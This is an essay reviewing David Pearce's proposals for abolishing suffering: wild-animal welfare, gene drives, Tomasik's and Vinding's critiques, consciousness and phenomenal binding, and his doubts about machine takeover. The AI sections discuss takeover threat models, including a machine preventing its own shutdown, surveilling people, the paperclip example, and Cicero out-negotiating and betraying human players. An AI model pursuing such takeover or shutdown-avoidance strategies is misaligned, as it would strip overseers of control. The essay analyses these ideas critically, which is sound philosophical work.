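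He calls the assumption behind this the Principle of Weak Benevolence. Our descendants need not be kinder than we are, because most people will do the kind thing if it requires almost no sacrifice. In his example, most shoppers still buy free-range eggs if battery eggs are a penny cheaper, but free-range sales fall sharply if the difference is 20 pence. Pearce cites no sales figures, and he calls it "a big if" whether the sacrifice can become that small. Still, the principle is a useful test of his other proposals.

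In 2012 Pearce thought that printed gourmet steaks of cultured meat might arrive within a decade or so. Singapore approved the first sales of cultured meat in 2020 and the United States followed in 2023, but the meat remained scarce and expensive, and by the end of 2025 several US states had banned it.

In "A Welfare State for Elephants?" (2012, revised in 2015), Pearce turns to wild animals and deliberately picks an easy case. Elephants are large, long-lived plant-eaters, and healthy adults have few predators other than humans. His plan includes vaccinations, GPS tracking, emergency food in droughts and false teeth, because an elephant's last set of molars wears out in its late fifties and it then starves. It also includes contraception. In good conditions, an elephant population can grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year, enough to double in about 16 years, and without contraception the herds would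 end up starving in a ruined habitat.

Pearce estimates that all this would cost two to three billion dollars a year for Africa's roughly 500,000 elephants, or about $5,000 each. He calls this a back-of-an-envelope figure and suspects it is too high, since most elephants would need only a few hundred dollars' worth of chips, vaccines and contraception.

Pearce answers the objection that the money should go to poor humans by saying that it should be allocated by sentience, not species. But even on those terms the full plan looks like poor value. Charities that hand out mosquito nets can save a child's life for roughly $5,000, and his cautious estimate is that an elephant is no more sentient than a toddler. He concedes that the case for ending factory farming first is "more compelling". The plan would cost the weakly benevolent well over 20 pence. It makes more sense as a demonstration that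 people could look after a wild species if they wanted to.

Lions are a harder case because they have to kill to live. In "Reprogramming Predators" (2009, revised in 2015), Pearce considers letting predators die out through long-acting contraception, and also using contraception to limit the numbers of zebra and buffalo they would have eaten. He also considers altering lions' behaviour and feeding them cultured meat. He mentions rats that experimenters steer through electrodes in their pleasure centres, and Kamunyak, a Kenyan lioness who adopted baby oryxes at least six times between 2002 and 2004.

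Pearce responds to the objection that a lion that doesn't hunt is no longer a real lion. He asks why a creature's nature should be beyond change if it causes terrible suffering, and points out that nobody in a world without predation would think of introducing it. This is a good challenge to anyone who finds predation beautiful.

The ecology is much less convincing. One unusual lioness is weak evidence. The zebra would also depend on contraceptives that someone has to keep paying for. If a war or a budget cut stopped the supply, the zebra would multiply and starve, with no lions left to check them. Pearce wants exhaustive computer modelling before anyone acts, but modelling can't guarantee that the wildlife agency supplying the contraceptives will last for centuries.

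### Gene drives

In "Compassionate Biology" (2016), Pearce proposes gene drives as a cheaper way to help animals. Nobody could track and treat mice or insects one by one, but a gene drive spreads by itself as animals breed. An animal normally passes a given gene variant to half its offspring. A drive combines the desired variant with the instructions for CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching place on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the damage by copying the drive across. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and the copying repeats when they produce their own eggs and sperm.

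Pearce's example is a low-pain version of SCN9A, the gene he also suggests that parents could choose for their children. To see how fast it could spread, suppose that 1 animal in 100 starts with two copies of the drive, that animals mate at random, that the copying never fails and that the drive does no harm. After n generations, the share of animals without the drive is

0.99^(2ⁿ)

After eight generations, 92 per cent of animals carry the variant, and after ten, almost all do. An ordinary variant that was neither useful nor harmful would stay at around 1 per cent. Ten generations of elephants take roughly 250 years, which fits Pearce's estimate of two or three centuries. He expects two or three decades for small vertebrates and two or three years for fast-breeding insects.

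Pearce puts the cost at about $10,000 per species, the price of two years' care for one elephant, and at several hundred million dollars for the whole non-human living world. That total seems to cover only vertebrates. At $10,000 each, the roughly 50,000 vertebrate species he counts would cost $500 million, but the roughly one million insect species biologists have named would add $10 billion. The $10,000 also covers only the laboratory tools, not the field trials and long-term monitoring that he says each drive would need.

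Several things could stop a gene drive. It can't spread in species that reproduce asexually. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut badly, leaving a site that CRISPR no longer recognises. If the drive harms its carriers, animals with the resistant site will have more offspring and gradually replace them. Somebody could also release a second drive to block the first. Pearce acknowledges these problems and suggests targeting sites where a resistant mutation would itself be harmful, replacing drives that fail, and keeping a "reversal" drive ready in case something goes wrong.

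So a lot depends on whether feeling less pain harms a wild animal. People with high pain tolerance manage well, but they have access to medical care that wild animals lack. Pearce himself reports that low-pain versions of SCN9A go with a weaker sense of smell, because the same sodium channel works in the nose, and a mouse that can't smell a cat is more likely to be caught. He argues that evolution misses some useful traits because it can't plan ahead, which is why no animal has wheels. But this argument doesn't apply to SCN9A, because the versions he proposes to spread already occur naturally, a fact he presents as an advantage. Their rarity suggests, though it doesn't prove, that they have drawbacks.

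Less sensitivity to pain would also do little for an animal that is starving, suffocating or terrified. Pearce wants to alter mood genes as well, but his list includes the serotonin transporter gene, whose link with depression has not held up. Fast-breeding species produce far more young than can survive, so most would still die early.

By the end of 2025 nobody had released an engineered gene drive into the wild. That August the government of Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a project that hoped eventually to use one against mosquitoes. Using gene drives to help animals would mean accepting risks as well as spending money. A drive can spread across borders, and Pearce himself warns that a terrorist could use one to make mosquito bites lethal. People who would gladly pay a penny more for eggs may not accept such risks to help mice.

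### Two friendly critics

In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, Brian Tomasik (2016) credits Pearce with helping him make suffering his priority, but explains why he works on other things. He doubts that people will pay to help wild animals when they won't even outlaw factory farming. People still argue over using gene drives on mosquitoes to save human lives, so he can hardly imagine them taking such risks for the insects' benefit. He would rather work with human selfishness by encouraging economic activity that happens to reduce the number of wild animals, especially invertebrates. This requires less of people, but many readers will find it bleaker than anything Pearce proposes because it aims for fewer animals rather than happier ones.

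Tomasik also doubts that gradients of bliss would last. Evolution produced creatures that feel both pleasure and pain, so the capacity to suffer may give them an advantage. If it does, people who kept it would outcompete those who gave it up, unless a single world authority stopped the competition.

Pearce had already answered a similar objection in "Utopian Neuroscience" with forecasts about parental choice and rationed births. Parents' preference for happy children wouldn't settle the matter, because the advantage could be economic or military. Central control of births might settle it, but that would require an authority much like the one Tomasik describes.

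Vinding, in *Priorities for reducing suffering*, stays closer to the book he edited. He thinks humanity should ideally abolish suffering, provided that this is the best way to minimise it, but he doubts that promoting the project is among the ten best uses of a dedicated person's time. He argues that the main obstacle is a lack of willingness, not of technique. He also thinks worst-case futures matter more because they would contain most of the suffering, and a future in which the project succeeds a century early is almost by definition not one of them.

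His last point is that the word "abolish" invites the objection that removing all suffering would be dangerous, whereas few people object to reducing intense suffering. The word also appeals to a known bias that makes people more eager to help 10 out of 10 than 10 out of 100.

One reply Vinding considers is that eradicating smallpox was plausibly the best protection against its ever spreading into space, so perhaps eradicating suffering is the best way to prevent its spread too. He answers that smallpox was a much simpler problem and did nothing useful for its hosts, while suffering evolved to serve a function. Another reply is that people don't act because they think the problem is hopeless, so a technical plan would motivate them. This is more or less Pearce's own defence. In *Paradise-Engineering, Reprogramming the Biosphere*, he describes much of his work over 20 or 25 years as showing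 that suffering in nature need not continue.

Vinding grants that hope helps, and says that Pearce's optimistic vision slowly eased him into caring about suffering. But he doesn't think hopelessness is the main obstacle, since people know how to end factory farming and most of them still pay for it.

Factory farming doesn't clearly favour Vinding's side. Both men think people are barely willing to help animals. Vinding concludes that we should make people more willing, and Pearce that we should make helping cheaper. Campaigners have argued against factory farms for decades, and cheap cultured meat might well achieve more. Vinding has the better case on wild animals, because cheaper technology doesn't remove the risks that put people off helping them.

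Pearce partly addresses worst-case futures in his essay on utilitronium. He writes that suffering in intelligent beings is a deep source of existential risk, because people who were happy by nature couldn't conceive of using a doomsday weapon. He gives no evidence for this. In "Utopian Neuroscience" he accepts that raising everyone's mood might instead make people more competitive, which he considers a grave danger in an age of nuclear weapons. His remedy is to increase empathy along with happiness, which is another thing nobody yet knows how to do.

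## Why Pearce doubts conscious computers and a machine takeover

In Parts IV and V, Pearce asks what experience is made of and which things can have it. He concludes that digital computers will never have minds, and that people who expect one to take over the world have too narrow an idea of intelligence. He bases both conclusions on his account of perception.

### The world inside the head

Vinding's "master key" is the idea that each of us lives in a simulation run by our own brain. In "Terminological Note for Philosophers" (2000), Pearce writes that the colourful, noisy world around us is such a simulation whether we are awake or asleep. The brain runs it freely in dreams, but when we open our eyes, signals from the optic nerve constrain it so that it tracks things that matter to our survival. These signals only select among states the brain could have produced anyway.

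Dreams are good evidence that a brain can produce a whole apparent world with very little input, but they don't show that we never see the real one. Seeing a tree requires a brain process, but that doesn't mean we see the process instead of the tree, just as hearing a friend over the phone doesn't mean we hear only the phone. Whether or not we see the real world, the experience itself happens in the brain, and Pearce wants to know what kind of physical thing it is.

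### What the physical world is made of

In *Non-Materialist Physicalism* (2014, revised in 2017), Pearce starts from the Hard Problem, the question of why any physical process should feel like something. He accepts that the equations of physics describe everything that happens, but they describe only how things behave and relate to each other. For example, we can use an electron's mass and charge to predict how it will behave, but we can't learn from them what it is in itself.

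Our own experience is the only part of the physical world that we know from the inside. Pearce therefore guesses that the equations of physics describe experience everywhere, and that the fields of physics are fields of extremely simple experience. Schopenhauer and Bertrand Russell held related views, and the philosopher Galen Strawson has defended one more recently. If Pearce is right, there is no unfeeling matter, so nobody has to explain how feeling arises from it.

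This is a huge leap from a small and unusual sample, since the only matter anyone knows from the inside is a living brain. Pearce replies that materialists make a leap too, because no experiment has shown that matter is unfeeling. That seems fair, but it doesn't favor either view. He also admits that nobody knows how to tell from the equations which experience goes with which state of a field.

### The binding argument

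Pearce thinks computers aren't conscious, even if everything is made of experience. His reason is phenomenal binding, the joining of many separate neural events into one unified experience. When you watch a red bus go past, different nerve cells respond to its colour, edges and motion, yet you see one moving red bus.

Pearce thinks that separate cells could never produce a unified experience. If somebody pricked every American's finger at the same moment, there would be hundreds of millions of small pains, but nobody would feel them all together, even if the people phoned each other. Similarly, if each of the brain's 86 billion neurons had a speck of experience, those specks should remain separate however many signals the neurons exchanged. Neuroscientists often suggest that the brain binds features by making the relevant cells fire at the same time. By this reasoning, timing alone would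 not be enough, because the pinpricks were also simultaneous and did not combine.

So he looks in physics for a true whole, and settles on quantum coherence. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states at once. Physicists call this combination coherent while its parts stay in step, and Pearce argues that a coherent state is a single thing rather than a collection of smaller ones. He suggests that the cells for red, edges and motion briefly enter one such state, and that this state is the experience of the bus.

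Pearce thinks digital computers couldn't do the same, because engineers design them so that each bit has a definite value of its own, and treat quantum effects as errors. With a faster chip or a better program, a computer would still be a collection of separate parts. He also thinks nobody could survive by "uploading" their mind to a computer. He leaves open whether quantum computers might one day have minds.

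Pearce acknowledges that none of this is established. He calls his prediction "bizarre" in the essay's abstract, and in "Humans and Intelligent Machines" (2012, revised in 2016) he describes his proposal as "little more than philosophical hand-waving".

Even if the theory is true, it doesn't quite support Pearce's conclusion about computers. He accepts that large physical systems pass through very brief superpositions, and he writes that quantum coherence can't do anything except bind. A chip should therefore also have brief moments of unified experience. He can say that these moments have nothing to do with the program, so a chatbot writing about sadness isn't sad. But this is a weaker claim than saying that nothing in the machine feels anything, and the difference ought to matter to someone who puts ending suffering first.

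Functionalists, who think a mental state is defined by the job it does, would reject the argument at a much earlier step. On their view, seeing one red bus just is having information about its colour, shape and motion available together, so that it can guide a single step back onto the pavement and a single report afterwards. Cells that exchange signals can do this. Pearce points out that some people with brain damage can't see motion, or can see only one object at a time, and he takes this to show how useful binding is. Functionalists would also expect these deficits if binding depends on the brain's wiring.

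Pearce considers one version of this reply, which compares the mind to a video-game character that looks whole although scattered bits of code produce it. He answers that the character looks whole only to the player, whose mind binds the parts together. His answer deals with the comparison, but it assumes that unified experience is more than the joint use of information, which functionalists deny.

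### Too warm and too wet

Physicists object more directly that coherent states in a brain would fall apart almost at once because warm, jostling molecules disturb them, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark published the best-known estimate in 2000. As Pearce reports the calculations, such states would last between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neurons work over thousandths of a second, so even the longest-lived states would vanish about ten billion times too soon.

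Pearce accepts the numbers but denies that they are a problem. He proposes that a mind consists of 10¹³ or more coherent "frames" per second, and compares it to a film, which looks continuous at only 24 frames per second. He isn't claiming that anyone notices events on that timescale. Sensory signals still arrive about a tenth of a second late, and they only select which frames the brain produces.

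Pearce appeals to natural selection to explain why the frames would depict a bus and not random noise. An animal with even a slight inherited tendency towards orderly frames would have an advantage, because a grazing animal that sees lions badly can still outlive others that see them worse. This would explain how the tendency spread once it existed. Pearce says the theory still lacks its Mendel, and it doesn't explain how a gene could influence anything so brief.

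The film comparison is also flawed, because a film looks continuous when the viewer's brain blends the frames, and Pearce knows there can be no viewer inside the head. He says he is explaining only the unity of experience at a single instant. But nobody can see a bus move in 10⁻¹³ seconds, so his theory leaves out part of the experience it was meant to explain.

### The proposed experiment

Unlike most theories of consciousness, Pearce's comes with a proposed test. Researchers would grow a network of nerve cells in a dish, train it to recognise several inputs, and record which cells fire together for each one. They would then look for quantum interference, the sign of a superposition, at timescales below a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds).

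If experimenters found no interference, quantum mechanics as Pearce understands it would break down in nerve cells and his theory would be false. It would also be false if they found interference unrelated to what the network was recognising. He predicts a perfect match, in which the interference involves all the cells that fire together for a given input and no others.

Pearce deserves credit for saying in advance what would prove him wrong. A result that matched his prediction would astonish neuroscientists and be strong evidence that the brain uses coherence. But it wouldn't show that the cells in the dish felt anything unless one also accepted his view of what matter is.

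Nobody is close to running the experiment. Pearce cites interference in carbon molecules of 60 and 70 atoms, and by 2019 physicists in Vienna had observed it in molecules of more than 25,000 atomic mass units. But a nerve cell is over a billion times heavier than those molecules, and it has to stay warm to work.

The most relevant recent argument is for a different quantum theory. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) reviews evidence that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, and argues that a quantum state in the tubes would solve the binding problem. The article contains no new data, and an anaesthetic could affect microtubules through ordinary chemistry. Pearce had already dismissed this kind of evidence in the book because he thought that finding quantum vibrations in microtubules would not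 cleanly test the best-known microtubule theory. That theory also changes the laws of quantum mechanics in a way he rejects.

### What the intelligence explosion leaves out

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one, which would do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce, built on this idea of an "intelligence explosion" to warn that such a machine might wipe out humanity.

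In "The Biointelligence Explosion" and "Humans and Intelligent Machines", Pearce objects that people who predict superintelligent machines are thinking of the kind of intelligence IQ tests measure. He wants to replace this idea of intelligence with full-spectrum superintelligence, which includes empathy and knowledge of conscious states as well as problem-solving. It would need a unified picture of the world, a self, an understanding of other minds, a sense of what matters, the ability to explore unfamiliar kinds of consciousness, and formal reasoning. He thinks formal reasoning is the only one of these that faster computers clearly help with.

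Pearce repeatedly calls formal reasoning on its own "autistic" and writes that autistic people can't read their own minds. The claim is untrue of a great many autistic people, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

Pearce imagines a tribe of brilliant people who have all been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that produces visual experiences and insists that they are important. He is right, but he can't explain why, and the others couldn't work it out by logic. Pearce thinks a digital computer lacks all experience in the way the tribe lacks sight. It would be ignorant of a basic feature of the universe, so he won't call it superintelligent.

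He also doubts that a computer has a self to improve. A program that rewrites itself might be no more than "an unusually virulent form of polymorphic malware". To take over, a machine would have to stop anyone from switching it off. Pearce thinks it would need to watch and control people everywhere, because human behaviour is too hard to predict.

Pearce expects people to stay in charge by improving themselves through gene editing, with AI as a tool. Software would simulate a genetic change before anyone made it, and the cleverer people who resulted would build better software. He expects changes passed on to children to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, though he hopes adults who edit their own genes will move faster. Meanwhile, he considers men with weapons, including AI weapons, a greater danger than rogue software.

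### Paperclips and kindness

Yudkowsky and Bostrom's standard example of a dangerous AI is one that turns the whole world into paperclips because its goal is to make as many as possible. They hold that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pearce disagrees. He argues that agony matters by its nature, so a machine that treats it as less important than paperclips has failed to understand something and isn't fully intelligent.

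This may be a reason not to call such a machine "superintelligent", but it wouldn't protect anybody. Pearce concedes that an unfeeling machine might convert the world into utilitronium, or into its miserable opposite, without understanding what it was doing. He also notes that a universe of paperclips could count as a good outcome for David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks coming into existence is always a harm. A strict negative utilitarian would have to agree, since paperclips don't suffer. This makes it hard for Pearce to call the result a failure of understanding.

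Pearce expects full-spectrum superintelligence to be kind. He models it on mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which people feel pain when they see someone get hurt. He argues that anyone who felt every creature's pain as their own couldn't hurt others for no reason. They might still look away or avoid people in pain.

A deeper problem is that Pearce's claim that nobody can be superintelligent while ignorant of other creatures' perspectives conflicts with the rest of the book. He hopes our descendants will be unable to suffer, and in his replies to objections he says they won't grasp how frightful suffering was. They would then lack the perspective he considers most important, much as the blind tribe lacks sight. If they met suffering creatures on another planet, they might not see the urgency of helping them.

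### Lacking experience and losing to humans

These essays claim that digital machines have no experience and that they therefore can't outperform or displace us. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Pearce observes that someone with the notation of a chess game can reproduce every move without knowing what the pieces felt like. A machine might likewise have no experience of the taste of pineapple and still run most of the economy.

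Pearce also needs the premise that some abilities people depend on are impossible without unified experience. He hedges this in the book, saying it is probably safest to be agnostic about whether robots will ever match humans in open-ended settings. By late 2026, the premise looked much weaker than it had in 2012.

Pearce illustrates the sense of what matters by contrasting savants who can name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Writing those proofs took some sense of which ideas were worth pursuing. Pearce could reply that this is formal reasoning, where he always expected machines to do well, and that people had chosen the problems, but writing such proofs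 is still very different from naming weekdays.

He also expected a rogue AI to fall victim to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes". But in 2022 researchers at Meta reported in *Science* that their program Cicero had scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray each other. A board game is far from a takeover, but the human players' cunning gave them little protection against Cicero.

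The evidence on self-improvement is more favourable to Pearce. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to write and test code, had cut Gemini's own training time by 1 per cent. People still set the task and decided how to measure success. This resembles the partnership Pearce forecast, except that the software is improving much faster than the people. None of these results involves moving around in an unpredictable physical environment, which Pearce thought a bumblebee did far better than the robots of his day.

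None of them settles whether machines have experience, either, because a system could produce the same proof with or without feelings. Pearce thought an unfeeling machine would have no grounds to discuss consciousness. Chatbots now discuss it fluently, but they learned from text written by conscious people. Someone who shares his view might argue that such systems support it, because they are extremely capable and seem to have no unified experience. But whether they have any is in dispute, and Pearce had argued that minds are so capable because of binding.

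### If Pearce might be wrong

Brian Tomasik replies that even a small probability of machine consciousness could dominate the calculation, because there may be far more machine minds than biological ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Pearce is 90 per cent sure of his theory and thinks that if it is wrong, there is a 10 per cent chance that digital minds can suffer. The overall chance that they can suffer is then 1 per cent. If there are eventually a thousand digital minds for every biological one, the expected number of digital minds that can suffer is ten times the number of biological minds.

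One can resist this argument by refusing to let huge numbers outweigh small probabilities, since otherwise almost any speculation about a large enough population could dominate one's priorities. But 1 per cent isn't an extremely small chance, and it would be odd to be much more than 90 per cent sure of a theory that depends on an untested prediction Pearce himself calls "bizarre". The argument should also worry him more than most people, because he puts preventing suffering above everything else.

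Vinding shares some of Pearce's scepticism about conscious machines. In the preface, though, he calls the claim that they are impossible a "surprising implication" of the theory, and describes the whole subject as "highly speculative stuff".
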